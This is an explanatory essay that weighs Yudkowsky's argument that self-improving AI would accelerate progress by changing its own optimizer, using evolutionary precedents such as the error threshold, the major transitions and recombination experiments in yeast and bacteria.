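# Natural selection, sex, brains, culture and science as precedents for a speedup from self-improving AI

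## The argument that changing the optimizer changes the pace

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence improves its own ability to design intelligent systems, uses that ability to make further improvements, and soon far exceeds human capability. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. One argument for expecting such an event is that, a few times in the history of life, the process that produces new designs itself changed, and progress then sped up. The usual precedents are natural selection, sexual reproduction, brains, language and science. On this argument, an AI able to redesign its own thinking would be the next and largest such change.

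Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), an AI theorist, made this argument in *Optimization and the Singularity*, a reply to the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had extended a graph of biological and economic growth into the future, and expected the next speedup to bring an economy that doubles about once a month. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong graph. They argued for weeks in late 2008, and Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) reprinted the exchange in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, with the post retitled "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion". "Foom" is their slang for a sudden runaway. Much of their disagreement was over what to count. Hanson counted populations and the resources they used, while Yudkowsky wanted to count good designs, which required defining what produces them.

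### Small targets in large spaces

An optimization process, or optimizer, reliably finds rare good designs in a large space of possible ones. Yudkowsky gives the example of a car. If its parts were put together at random, the result would almost certainly not roll. Very few of the possible arrangements make a working car, yet human engineers regularly find one. Natural selection finds rare designs too, since most arrangements of a cat's atoms are not alive.

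"Good" here means high in whatever ranking the process tends to climb. For engineers the ranking comes from what people want, and for natural selection it is efficiency at leaving copies. Yudkowsky treats this as an approximation, since neither ranking is fully consistent. For example, gene variant A can displace B, B can displace C, and C can displace A, so that the population keeps changing without optimizing anything.

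His *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) turns the picture into a number. List the possible outcomes, count those at least as good as the one the process reached, and divide by the total. Then take the reciprocal and its logarithm to base 2:

bits of optimization = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

A bit is the information that halves a set of equally likely possibilities. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of a process that reaches the second best of eight possible outcomes. Two of the eight, or one in four, are at least that good. The base-2 logarithm of four is 2, so the process has exerted 2 bits of optimization. Reaching the best outcome would take 3 bits, and reaching the worst would take none. A one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits, because halving a million possibilities twenty times leaves roughly one.

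Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can carry out this calculation for a cat or a car, and he offers it as an ideal that rougher measures approximate. The answer also depends on which outcomes one lists and how one weights them. A high count doesn't guarantee a valuable result. *How to measure optimisation power* gives the example of an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better.

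Counting bits also leaves out time and effort. A reader of Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) objected that on this measure alone, the best method is usually to try every possibility. The post had already suggested dividing the bits by the resources used. Yudkowsky calls the result intelligence, or efficient optimization. On that scale he ranks evolution far below human engineers, even though no engineer can yet build a butterfly, because evolution used a planet's worth of organisms and a few billion years.

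### The cat and the cycle that made it

The argument depends on a distinction between the things that improve and the process that improves them. Yudkowsky calls these the object level and the meta level. Before humans, the object level included dinosaurs, butterflies and cats. The meta level was the cycle that produced them, in which organisms mutate, reproduce, and leave more or fewer descendants depending on how well they are built. A cat is far more complicated than this cycle, but almost nothing in the cat's anatomy affects how the cycle works.

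Improvements build on one another at the object level. Once some animals have neurons, one side of a large body can signal to the other, and new body plans become possible. But the rules by which mutations arise and spread stay the same. Yudkowsky compares natural selection to an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Those programs can grow more elaborate without changing the interpreter. A protected level is a part of the optimizer that its own products do not rewrite.

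In human thought, too, the meta level, meaning the process that produces discoveries, stays mostly the same. People invent tools and theories, and each discovery makes others easier, but the brain that does the inventing has the same main parts it had when people first took up farming. Some inventions, such as writing and the experimental method, do reach the meta level because they change how people think, but Yudkowsky argues that they reach it only shallowly. The person who first worked out Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, did not thereby start reasoning by it. Yudkowsky suggests that trying to teach chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment would show how much such methods depend on the human brain.

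Readers of the 2008 post objected that brains rewire themselves constantly. Blind people who learn braille put their visual cortex to new use, and taxi drivers enlarge the hippocampus, a region that handles memory for places. Yudkowsky accepts this but holds that the machinery of adaptation, the rules by which a brain rewires itself in response to experience, stays constant even as the connections change. So a change of optimizer, meaning any event that alters the meta level, can be real and still leave a protected level in place. Science, for example, changed how people search for knowledge without changing the rules by which their brains adapt.

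### Three sources of speed

Optimization velocity is the rate at which an optimizer produces improvements. In *Life's Story Continues* (2008) Yudkowsky splits it into three parts.

- Slope is the quality of the designs near the current one: how many of them are better, by how much, and how easily a search comes upon them.
- Resources are what the search consumes, such as the number of individuals in a population or the computing power available to a fixed program.
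- Efficiency is how much searching a given quantity of resources yields, and it depends on how the optimizer is built.

Yudkowsky's example is an adaptation that lets animals get more food from the same territory. The adaptation is at the object level, but it supports a larger population, which produces more mutations per generation, so useful mutations appear sooner. The added resources may therefore increase velocity, though probably not in proportion. Suppose the benefits of useful mutations follow an exponential distribution, so that small benefits are common and large ones rare. The best of N draws then grows roughly as the logarithm of N. Yudkowsky therefore guesses that velocity rises with the logarithm of population size, until the population is so large that every nearby mutation already appears in each generation. On that guess, growing from 10,000 to 100,000 animals adds no more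 speed than growing from 1,000 to 10,000. He says that he eyeballed the relation without doing the mathematics, and that a laboratory could test it.

If population size and slope stay constant, so does velocity, and improvements accumulate linearly. If slope rises, progress accelerates even though the optimizer has not changed. An organism with more genes may have more places where a useful mutation can occur, and a society that knows more has more ideas to combine. Yudkowsky accepts that a rising slope alone can produce exponential growth.

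Selection can also produce what looks like a sudden break without speeding up. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky guesses that human ancestors pulled away from chimpanzees this way. On his account, modelling other minds helped them model their own, which helped with language, which made outwitting rivals more valuable, and so on. An acceleration in the record is therefore not by itself evidence that the optimizer changed.

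### The premises

With these terms in hand, the argument of *Optimization and the Singularity* comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. The meta level has rarely changed. Through most of Earth's history designs built on designs while the process behind them stayed the same.
2. When the meta level did change, as with sex or science, a new epoch began and everything went faster from there.
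3. An AI that could rewrite itself completely would have no protected level doing the optimizing.
4. Its progress over time would therefore look unlike all earlier history.

Yudkowsky attributes the rarity of such changes in biology to evolution's lack of foresight. A mutation that would speed up adaptation a thousand generations from now gets no advantage from that today, so it disappears unless it also helps its carriers within the next generation or two. The rarity of such changes in the fossil record is therefore not evidence that natural selection would be hard to improve on. He thinks a creative biologist could name five good improvements in five minutes.

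Yudkowsky uses "epoch" to mean a stretch of history during which the protected level doesn't change. Within an epoch, it makes sense to plot accumulated improvements against time, because the optimizer runs steadily in the background. This would stop making sense for an AI that rewrites itself. Its machine code and the laws of physics would still be fixed, but they don't do the designing, and each improvement to the AI's design methods would change the process that makes the next improvement. So Yudkowsky wants to plot optimized product against the optimization power put in, rather than against time. He argues that even if the relation between input and output stayed the same, the curve over time would be quite different once the output fed back into the input.

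None of this guarantees a takeoff. A weak AI would fail to improve itself, much like a chimpanzee asked to rewrite its own brain. Each further improvement might also require exponentially more rewriting than the last. Yudkowsky replies that selection pressure on the human lineage was roughly constant, and equal steps toward human intelligence do not seem to have taken exponentially longer.

He also expected the size of the effect to depend on how far a change reaches into the protected level. If the next big invention were a series of drugs that each added 5 IQ points, he could believe in an economy that doubles about every seven years, because the optimizer would be much the same as before. For a self-improving AI, he thought even Hanson's doubling time of one month was far too slow.

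Hanson called his reply "Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism", a label Yudkowsky rejected. In *Life's Story Continues*, Yudkowsky denies believing that an innovation's impact is proportional to how "meta" it is, and he accepts that some object-level innovations had enormous effects. For example, the controlled specialization of cells in animal bodies made a huge range of new designs possible without much changing how evolution searches.

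Yudkowsky does not claim that the history proves much. He writes that the analogies are "at best good for qualitative predictions", and that he chose them using beliefs he had not yet explained. *Surprised by Brains* (2008) is a dialogue between two observers who have never seen intelligence and are trying to guess what humans with language might do. The sceptic can argue that animal brains designed little in hundreds of millions of years, while the believer's only precedent for something so new is the first replicator. When a reader asked why this wasn't just a surface analogy, Yudkowsky answered that it was one, and that if it proved anything, the debate would have just ended. He wanted the dialogue to weaken the habit of dismissing an outcome because it sounds absurd.

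### What history can test

The historical record can help test the claims that the meta level rarely changed and that things sped up when it did. Testing them requires a list of changes to the optimizer, drawn up without looking at when the speedups came, and a measure of pace before and after each change. It also requires a way to rule out a steeper slope and larger resources as the cause. Deciding what belongs on the list is already difficult. Yudkowsky calls it a matter of taste whether the first cells changed the meta level, and when he comes to DNA he says his abstractions are breaking down. In his own test, Hanson starts with the big accelerations and looks for what preceded them.

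The claim that a self-rewriting AI would have no protected level is about the design of a machine, so historical evidence cannot settle it. The conclusion about the AI's progress is a forecast, which history can support only indirectly, by showing how large the effects of past changes to optimizers were and how soon they appeared. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, later proposed expressing the rival positions as curves of return on investment, so that historical observations could contradict them.

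The cases, and what each has to show for the argument to work:

- Natural selection sets the baseline. It is an optimizer that nobody designed, and it takes millions of years to produce a complex new design; cells and DNA are the earliest candidates for a change in how it worked.
- Sexual recombination, the shuffling of genes from two parents, is Yudkowsky's "archetypal example" of a change to the optimizer. It should show a simple alteration of the cycle speeding up adaptation in general.
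- Animal brains should show how little an optimizer matters when its results do not accumulate. What a cat learns dies with the cat, and a beaver can build a dam but could never work out how to build a hive.
- Language and cumulative culture should show the pace jumping once skills and artefacts could build up across generations.
- The interval between the first anatomically modern humans and the first signs of modern behaviour bears on delay, that is, how long a new optimizer may exist before its effects become visible.
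- Farming, writing, science and industry should show large accelerations while the brain stayed fixed. Yudkowsky doubts that a hundred times as many people meant a hundred times as much accumulated thought, and he values farming chiefly because it led to writing and to people who could spend their lives on one subject.

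## Natural selection and the early changes to how it worked

Before life began, nothing in the universe kept a good design and built on it. Some stars burn longer than others, but a long-lived star does not pass its structure on to later stars. Every design had to appear from scratch by chance, which takes about a trillion tries for a design that takes 40 bits to specify.

Natural selection begins when things copy themselves, the copies vary, and some variants leave more copies than others. If a chain has 100 units, each of four possible kinds, and one arrangement works best, blind search would need about 10⁶⁰ tries to find it. But if each correct unit makes the chain copy itself slightly better, better chains become common, and the next round of variation starts from them. The search can then settle one position at a time, in at most four tries each, so 400 tries are enough. Real genes interact,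 which makes real searches much harder, but selection still saves effort in the same way, because each round starts from the successes of the last.

### How early it began

*The nature of the last universal common ancestor* (Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues, 2024) dated the ancestor of all living cells to about 4.2 billion years ago (range 4.09 to 4.33 billion). It used five pairs of genes, each produced by a duplication before this ancestor lived. Both genes in a pair then passed through the same splits between species, so each fossil date could fix two points on the gene tree instead of one. The ancestor's reconstructed genome has about 2.75 million bases, the letters of the genetic code, and encodes about 2,600 proteins, which is within the range of modern bacteria. The ancestor probably also had an early immune system, which suggests that viruses were already attacking cells.

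The date is less certain than its narrow range suggests. Fossils from this period are scarce and contested, and the estimate depends heavily on which genes are used. *An estimate of the deepest branches of the tree of life* (2022) reports that one large set of genes had dated the ancestor to 3.6 to 4.2 billion years ago, while ribosomal genes alone gave about 7 billion, which is older than the Earth.

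If the 2024 date is right, the common ancestor of living organisms lived only about 300 million years after the impact that formed the Moon and would have sterilized the young planet. It already had the genetic code and the machinery for making proteins, so some of the largest changes to how selection worked would fall within the first tenth of Earth's history. Nobody can compare the pace before and after those changes, because comparing the genomes of living organisms does not reveal any organism older than their common ancestor.

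### The error threshold

The first copying was probably inaccurate, and inaccuracy limits how much a lineage can inherit. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the limit in 1971. Imagine a population of molecules that copy themselves. The best sequence is L bases long and makes σ copies for every one that an average competitor makes. At each base, copying goes wrong with probability u. The whole sequence then comes out right with probability (1 − u)^L, which is close to e^(−uL) when u is small. The best sequence keeps its place only if its advantage makes up for the copies it loses to error:

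σ × e^(−uL) > 1, and therefore L < ln σ ÷ u

If the best sequence has a tenfold advantage and copying gets 1% of bases wrong, selection can maintain a sequence of at most about 230 bases (ln 10 ÷ 0.01). Above that length, faulty copies build up faster than selection removes them, and the best sequence disappears despite its advantage.

The limit depends far more on copying accuracy than on advantage. Raising the advantage from 10 to 100 only doubles the limit, to about 460 bases, while cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% multiplies it by ten. At one error in a hundred million bases, roughly the rate in mammals, the limit is about 230 million bases. The formula also gives a rough bound for the last universal common ancestor. To maintain 2.75 million bases with a tenfold advantage, it could make no more than about one error per 1.2 million bases. It could have copied somewhat less accurately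 if many of those bases had no function.

*Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (Szathmáry, 2015) describes the problem that poor copying posed for early life. Selection could maintain only single genes, which competed with one another. Eigen proposed a solution called the hypercycle, a system of genes that help to copy each other. But a hypercycle is vulnerable to parasites, which are genes that benefit from this help and copy themselves faster, but don't help the others.

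Longer genomes required more accurate copying. Early genes were probably made of RNA, a relative of DNA that can both store information and do chemical work. Once proteins took over most of the chemical work, genes could specialize in storage, which DNA does more accurately than RNA. Proteins could also check each copy and repair mistakes. *Growth Parameter Components of Adaptive Specificity during Experimental Evolution* reports that bacteria with defects in proofreading and repair can mutate 100 to 1,000 times as often as normal ones. By Eigen's formula, proofreading and repair therefore allow a genome to be 100 to 1,000 times as long.

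This changed the optimizer, because copying is part of the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection, and the change was made by selection's own products. A cat's repair enzymes, unlike its bones, affect how cats evolve, and the genes for those enzymes mutate and spread like any others. In biology, the object level can therefore rewrite part of the meta level. The gain here was mainly in capacity. A more accurate copier makes fewer variants, including useful ones, so it may even search more slowly in the short run, but over a long run its lineage can keep far more of what the search finds.

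### How fast selection can gather information

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), the geneticist Motoo Kimura tried to quantify the speed of selection. He defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that a genome would arise by chance, which is close to Yudkowsky's bits of optimization.

In a simple version of the argument, two parents have four offspring, and only the best two survive to breed. Selection has halved the possibilities, which is one bit. If two of 16 offspring survive, selection has halved the possibilities three times, which is three bits. In an earlier post, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky used this reasoning to estimate that mammals get roughly one bit per generation. All the useful mutations in the gene pool have to share that bit.

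Kimura tied the rate at which natural selection adds genetic information to the fitness a population loses while a better gene variant replaces a worse one. He put that loss at 0.199 in natural-logarithm units, which comes to about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that higher animals had gained about 100 million bits since the start of the Cambrian period, which he placed 500 million years ago.

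Yudkowsky also tried to work out how much information selection could maintain. He assumed one bit of selection per generation and one copying error per hundred million bases, and concluded that the meaningful part of the human genome must fit into 25 megabytes. He then wrote a simulation to check this, which gave a different result. The programmer Wei Dai rewrote the simulation and found that the maintainable information rose with the inverse square of the mutation rate, far more steeply than Yudkowsky had assumed. Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte calculation, but still thought that about one bit per generation fitted the observed pace of evolution.

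Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, showed why the early limits were too strict. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of different outcomes away from what chance alone would produce. If selection fully determines 50 bases, that makes 100 bits, since picking one of four letters takes two. But selection can also tilt the odds slightly at thousands of places in the genome, and these small shifts add up. Their bound is:

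information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

N is the size of the population, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction or 2 when selection acts on both parents. C is the cost of selection, which measures in bits how much individuals differ in reproductive success. If half the population leaves no offspring and each member of the other half leaves twice the average number, C is one bit. The early theory would allow a gain of one bit in that generation, while the new bound allows up to 10,000 bits in an asexual population of 10,000.

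How close a population can get to the bound depends on how selection is spread over the genome. If selection is so strong that a single gene variant takes over in one generation, the gain is only one bit per bit of cost, as in the early theory. Most of that cost goes into making the variant spread quickly, which adds nothing to the final result. When selection on each gene is weak, the gain can approach N bits per bit of cost. With an effective population of 10,000 and a cost of just 0.03 bits, the bound allows 600 bits per generation, enough to specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and some probably changed direction and undid earlier gains.

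Their proof covers only the accumulation of information. They could not find a general bound on maintaining it, though they worked out particular cases. Under strong selection, the amount that a given cost can maintain is proportional to 1/u, as Eigen's formula suggests. Under weak selection, it can reach N/u when mutations are rare. When mutations are common, it is about 1/(4u²), the same inverse-square form that Wei Dai's program produced. In one simulation, 40 individuals with 1,000 genes maintained 88 bits at a cost of 0.0012 bits per generation. These high figures depend on recombination. Without it, a population can maintain only about ln(N)/u bits, however high the cost, so limits like Eigen's still apply to asexual life.

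One bit per generation is therefore a poor constant to compare with the pace of human invention. The maximum rate rises with population size, which is a resource, and with the number of genes that jointly shape a trait, which is closer to the structure of the optimizer. Either could have changed gradually, without any event that a historian of life would list.

### The major evolutionary transitions

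In 1995, John Maynard Smith and Szathmáry listed what they called the major evolutionary transitions. *Early evolution without a tree of life* gives the original eight as replicating molecules in compartments, chromosomes, DNA and protein, eukaryotic cells (cells with a nucleus), sexual populations, multicellular life, colonies, and human societies. Many of these transitions changed how organisms store and transmit information. After many of them, things that had reproduced on their own could reproduce only as parts of something larger.

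Not every entry on the list did both. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025) reports the criticism that the list lacks unity, since people in a society with language do not merge into a new individual. Some biologists now count only the mergers, which excludes sex and language, as *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* (2024) notes. Those are two of the events that matter most to Yudkowsky's argument.

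Szathmáry kept both criteria in his 2015 revision, in separate columns, and cut the list to seven transitions. He also dropped sex. Mating pairs do not become parts of larger organisms or produce further mating pairs as units, and sex seems to have arisen along with the eukaryotic cell. So Yudkowsky's archetypal change of optimizer no longer has an entry of its own. A change of optimizer has to affect how variants arise, how accurately they are copied, or what selection acts on. By that test the revised list looks like this:

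| Transition | What changed | Effect on the meta level |
|---|---|---|
| Protocells, the first simple cells | Genes share a compartment, and later a chromosome | Disputed |
| Genetic code and bacterial-type cells | Genes store instructions while proteins do the chemical work | Yes, through copying and repair |
| Eukaryotic cells | One cell takes in another; the nucleus and sex appear | Yes, chiefly through sex |
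| Plastids, which carry out photosynthesis in plants | A captured bacterium moves genes to the host's nucleus | Little; mainly new designs |
| Multicellularity | Cells with the same genes specialize | Little; mainly new designs |
| Social insects and similar animal societies | Some members reproduce while others work | Little; mainly new designs |
| Human societies with language | People pass on skills and ideas in words | Yes, a second kind of inheritance |

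The genetic code shows how hard the line is to draw. An RNA molecule that does chemical work must also be easy to copy, and these demands conflict because a larger set of bases would make it a better catalyst but cause more copying errors. Proteins escape the conflict because they do not have to copy themselves, so the code opened up an enormous range of new designs. *Life's Story Continues* suggests that perhaps anything that reshapes the search so drastically should count as a change to the meta level. But if opening up many new designs is enough to count as a change of optimizer, the speedup that follows is unsurprising and does little to support the argument. The accurate copying that proteins made possible is a better reason to count the code as a change to the meta level.

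Cells are even harder to classify. Yudkowsky calls them a matter of taste because a cell boundary doesn't change the basic cycle but makes a set of genes share the same fate. He thinks that anyone who counts sex as a change to the meta level should count cells too. A reader objected that the boundary may first have helped by keeping chemicals close together so that they reacted faster, which would make it an ordinary improvement. Yudkowsky agreed that this was probably the immediate advantage, but said that cells also settled the conflict between selfish and cooperating genes, a larger effect that arose by accident.

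Szathmáry describes how early cells could have held back parasitic genes. In his model, each protocell contains several copies of a few different genes and needs all of them in order to grow. A parasitic gene that copies itself quickly becomes more common within its cell. But cells with a balanced mixture divide sooner, and because genes are split randomly between the two daughter cells, some daughters get a better mixture than their parent had. Selection among cells can then hold back a parasite that would win among free molecules. This is a good reason to count cells as a change of optimizer, since whole groups of genes now live or die together. Selection among cells also let several genes persist side by side when copying was still too inaccurate to maintain one long genome.

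Such changes may take a long time to have their full effect. Szathmáry notes that new systems of inheritance can at first pass on only a few types, and only later evolve the open-ended variety of DNA or language.

### Whether selection can improve itself

According to Yudkowsky, a mutation that speeds up evolution can spread only if it also brings an immediate advantage. Several of the early changes could meet this condition. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (2023) gives chromosomes as an example. Genes on the same chromosome are copied at the same time, which reduces competition between them, and they end up in the same offspring, so fewer offspring lack a gene they need. Besides these immediate benefits, chromosomes later made complex gene networks possible. Accurate copying also helps immediately, because most mutations that have any effect are harmful. In a laboratory experiment,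 Zheng et al. (2020) put a yellow fluorescent protein under strong selection and then began selecting for a different colour. The strongly selected proteins folded more reliably, which improved them immediately and also helped them reach the new colour sooner.

Raising the mutation rate is harder to sustain. *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* reports that six of 12 populations in Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with the bacterium *E. coli* came to mutate about 100 times as often as their ancestor. A gene that causes this can spread by sharing a genome with a useful mutation, but harmful mutations pile up as well, and most of the fast-mutating lineages later evolved lower rates. According to the experiment's website, The LTEE, the rate tends to fall in stages because a strain that halves its mutation rate avoids half the harm and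 still produces 50 times as many useful mutations as one that returns to the ancestral rate.

Barnett, Meister and Rainey, in *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025), tested whether selection could favour the ability to evolve. They used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium with two forms that each create conditions favouring the other. One makes cellulose and forms a mat on the surface of the broth. The other makes no cellulose and lives within the mat, where it uses up oxygen and so gives surface-dwellers an advantage again. The researchers required each lineage to switch back and forth between the two forms, and started every stage from a single colony so that each switch needed a new mutation. Lineages had six days to stop forming mats and three to start again. Any that failed went extinct, and a copy of a surviving lineage took its place.

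The experiment ran for three years with four groups of eight lineages. In two groups, the winning lineages had broken repair genes and mutated 300 and 350 times as often across the whole genome. A third group died out around the 48th switch. In the fourth, which completed 80 switches, one lineage took over without any rise in its general mutation rate.

Instead, it had one extremely changeable gene. The group's 548 mutations fell in 84 genes, but over time most of the switches came to depend on a single regulatory gene. The cell sometimes mistakenly makes an extra copy of a seven-base stretch near the start of that gene. Cells read genes three bases at a time, so seven extra bases scramble everything after them and turn the gene off. Losing the extra copy turns it back on, and so does gaining two more, because 21 is a multiple of three. Each extra copy also makes another copying mistake more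 likely. With five extra copies, the gene mutated about 10,000 times as often as in the ancestor. As this way of switching spread, the extinction rate per switch fell from 26% to 10%.

Barnett and colleagues then founded 32 new lineages from a strain with one extra copy. They cut the population size by a factor of 30 and allowed only 24 hours for each switch. Most lineages made the first switch by dropping the extra copy, and all of those died at the next switch. The survivors had added copies. After ten switches they had eight extra copies on average, and some had 16.

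This counts against a strict version of Yudkowsky's claim, though not against the claim that changes to the meta level are rare. Each mutation did help immediately, by giving the cell the form it needed. But many different mutations could do that, and which ones lasted depended on how easily the lineage could make its next switch. So selection acted on the ability to evolve quickly, over much longer than two bacterial generations. The researchers call their setup contrived and say that selection this strict on whole lineages is probably uncommon in nature. They expect it mainly in microbes that have to keep changing to escape a host's immune system, and disease-causing bacteria do have many such changeable genes. One of Yudkowsky's readers made a similar point in 2008, arguing that arms races with parasites favor fast evolution in the short term too.

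The improvement was also narrow. The bacteria became quick at moving between two forms that their ancestors had already needed dozens of times, but this gave them no way to prepare for anything new. That limits the claim in a Max Planck Society press statement, *Adaptation with foresight* (2025), that the results challenge the view of evolution as lacking foresight. There was some wider benefit. When mat-forming lineages used the repeats to switch, 21% of the switches came with additional mutations, compared with 6% of other switches, and at least some of these mutations raised fitness. Barnett and colleagues think that lineages that switched early had more time to adapt in other ways. The only general increase in mutation came from the broken repair genes in the other two groups, the same kind of change that most of Lenski's fast-mutating lineages later partly reversed.

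## Whether sexual recombination sped up adaptation

Sexual recombination alters the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection itself, because it changes which mutations can end up in the same individual, though it creates no new ones. If Yudkowsky's argument is right, this should have sped up adaptation. Biologists can test this directly in yeast and bacteria by allowing recombination in some populations, preventing it in others, and keeping other conditions nearly the same.

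### Two ways to rescue a useful mutation

When two useful mutations arise in different members of an asexual population, they stay in separate lines of descent. Unless one mutation arises again in the other's line, it can spread to the whole population only by driving out the other. Biologists call this clonal interference. The geneticists Ronald Fisher and Hermann Muller argued in the early 1930s that sex removes the problem. If a carrier of one mutation mates with a carrier of the other, some of their offspring inherit both.

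Sex also helps when a useful mutation arises in an individual that already carries harmful ones. In an asexual lineage, descendants inherit all of these mutations together. Either the harmful mutations keep the useful one from spreading, or they spread with it, which biologists call hitchhiking. Recombination moves the useful mutation into other genomes, where selection can act on it separately from the harmful ones.

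An example shows how much an asexual population can lose to clonal interference. In a population of 1,000,000, where useful mutations arise at a rate of 0.00001 per individual per generation, ten arise each generation. If each gives a 5% advantage, most still disappear while they are rare, because luck affects the survival of a few carriers more than a 5% advantage does. The chance that a mutation survives this stage is about twice its advantage, or 10%, so about one per generation becomes established. An established mutation here has reached about 20 copies and is unlikely to disappear by chance.

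A useful mutation whose copies increase by 5% per generation takes about 200 generations to spread from 20 copies to half the population. In that time about 200 other useful mutations become established, all but a dozen or so of them in individuals that lack the first. An asexual population will lose most of these, though sexual recombination could in principle combine them.

In a population of only 1,000, by contrast, a useful mutation becomes established about once in 1,000 generations and spreads in fewer than 100. Each one has usually finished spreading before the next becomes established, so sex has almost nothing to combine. In Yudkowsky's terms, recombination makes the search more efficient, but how much it helps depends on resources, here the number of individuals.

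### Yeast and bacteria with and without sex

In 2016 McDonald, Rice and Desai reported an experiment with six sexual and twelve asexual populations of baker's yeast. Each population started from a single clone and had an effective size of about 100,000 cells. All of them reproduced by dividing, as yeast usually does, but the researchers made the sexual ones mate every 90 generations. They had inserted drug-resistance genes so that they could kill any cells that had not mated. After about 1,000 generations and 11 rounds of mating, the sexual populations had gained significantly more fitness than the asexual ones.

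The researchers then sequenced the DNA of four populations of each kind to find out why. In the asexual populations, 143 of the 183 mutations they detected took over completely. In the sexual populations only 27 of 167 did, even though these populations had adapted faster. Much of what spread in the asexual populations was useless. Of the 27 mutations there that left the protein unchanged, 20 took over, while no mutation of this kind took over in the sexual populations. Mutations in the asexual populations rose and fell in groups. Each group that took over contained at least one useful mutation, and some also contained clearly harmful ones.

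The team found no harmful mutation that took over in a sexual population. One mutation that did take over was harmful when they put it into the ancestor, but it was useful in the evolved strain. So sex worked through both mechanisms, bringing useful mutations together and separating them from harmful ones. The experiment also shows that the number of genetic changes is a poor measure of how fast a population is adapting.

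An earlier experiment tested Fisher and Muller's idea by varying how many mutations were competing. If recombination helps by reducing competition between useful mutations, it should help most when there are many of them. Cooper (2007), in *Recombination Speeds Adaptation by Reducing Competition between Beneficial Mutations*, used *E. coli* carrying the F plasmid, a loop of DNA that can move from one bacterium to another and take some of its host's genes along. He deleted a plasmid gene needed for the transfer in half the lines. Half the lines of each kind also had a broken repair gene, which raised their mutation rate about thirtyfold. Each of the four combinations had eight lines, which evolved for 1,000 generations.

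| Mutation rate | Fitness gain with recombination | Fitness gain without |
|---|---|---|
| High | 43% | 32% |
| Low | 32% | 29% |

Recombination added about 11 percentage points at the high mutation rate and 3 at the low one, so it helped more than three times as much when more mutations were competing.

Cooper also followed a useful mutation in a single gene. From when he first detected it, the mutation took an average of 300 generations to spread to every cell with recombination, and 900 without. In the two lines without recombination, carriers were at first 3.4% and 4.6% fitter than other cells alive at the same time, but later 2.6% and 0.1% less fit. The carriers had not deteriorated compared with the ancestor, so their rivals must have acquired useful mutations of their own. Nothing similar happened in the recombining lines. This evidence comes from only six lines, but it shows the competition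 between useful mutations directly, not just its effect on the final result.

These gains are much smaller than the arithmetic might suggest. Even at the high mutation rate, recombination increased the total improvement by only about a third. The arithmetic assumed an endless supply of equally useful mutations that keep their full value when combined, but real populations may soon run out of large improvements, or two improvements may not work together.

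### When useful mutations do not add up

Rokyta, Joyce and colleagues (2011), in *Epistasis between Beneficial Mutations and the Phenotype-to-Fitness Map for a ssDNA Virus*, tested pairs of mutations for epistasis, which means that the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present. They took nine mutations that each made a virus of *E. coli* grow faster, and built viruses with 18 of the 36 possible pairs. Every double mutant grew more slowly than the sum of its two mutations' separate effects would predict. Only one grew significantly faster than the fitter of its two single mutants, and six grew significantly more slowly. Two of the 18 double mutants grew more slowly than the original virus.

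In this virus, selection would have removed most of the combinations of useful mutations that recombination produced. The results fit well with a simple model in which the mutations all push some underlying trait in the same direction and growth is fastest at an intermediate value. The original virus was already close to that value, so one mutation was often enough to reach or pass it, and a second went too far. Rokyta and colleagues expect that a virus further from its optimum could show a different pattern, so their result does not mean that useful mutations generally combine badly.

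The benefit of recombination can also depend on the task. In *Sexual recombination and increased mutation rate expedite evolution of Escherichia coli* (2017), Peabody, Li and Kao gave bacteria increasing doses of one of two antibiotics. Resistance to chloramphenicol seems to come from many small improvements, and recombining populations with a raised mutation rate acquired it faster than asexual ones. Resistance to trimethoprim comes mainly from a sequence of large improvements in one gene, and for this drug a higher mutation rate helped but recombination made little difference.

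In a third test, growth on glycerol, the recombining populations ended up growing faster than the non-recombining ones when both had a raised mutation rate. The researchers had expected recombination to add little, because they thought a few mutations with large effects would produce most of the improvement. When they rebuilt combinations of mutations from one of the populations with a raised mutation rate, most double mutants grew faster than the corresponding single mutants, and every triple mutant grew faster than the corresponding double mutants. Unlike the virus's mutations, these mutations reinforced one another.

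### The speed limit that remains with sex

Recombination does not remove interference completely, because genes close together on a chromosome usually pass to offspring together. A centimorgan is a length of chromosome that averages one crossover per hundred transmissions from parent to offspring. A Morgan is a hundred centimorgans.

Weissman and Barton (2012), in *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations*, worked out how much interference is left. Their model is close to a best case: useful mutations never run out, and their advantages multiply. Suppose that B useful mutations would take over per generation if none interfered with any other, and that the genome is R Morgans long. The actual rate is then roughly:

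useful mutations taking over per generation = B ÷ (1 + 2B ÷ R)

However large B becomes, the rate cannot exceed R ÷ 2, or one mutation per centimorgan every 200 generations. For a genome of 3,500 centimorgans, about the length of the human genome, the maximum is 17.5 mutations per generation.

The population of a million in the earlier example had a B of one. With a genome of this length, interference between neighbouring genes would reduce its rate by only about 5%. If B were 35, the rate would be about 12 per generation, and if B were 350, only about 17, so ten times as many useful mutations would raise the rate by less than half. The limit is even tighter when mutations have large advantages, because they interfere with each other even on different chromosomes.

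In simulations, the rate of adaptation kept rising beyond this limit, but very slowly. Weissman and Barton suggest that it may rise with the logarithm of population size. Yudkowsky guessed at the same curve, though here interference produces it. Without interference, the rate rises in direct proportion to population size. Sex keeps the rate proportional up to larger population sizes, so a population gains more from additional individuals.

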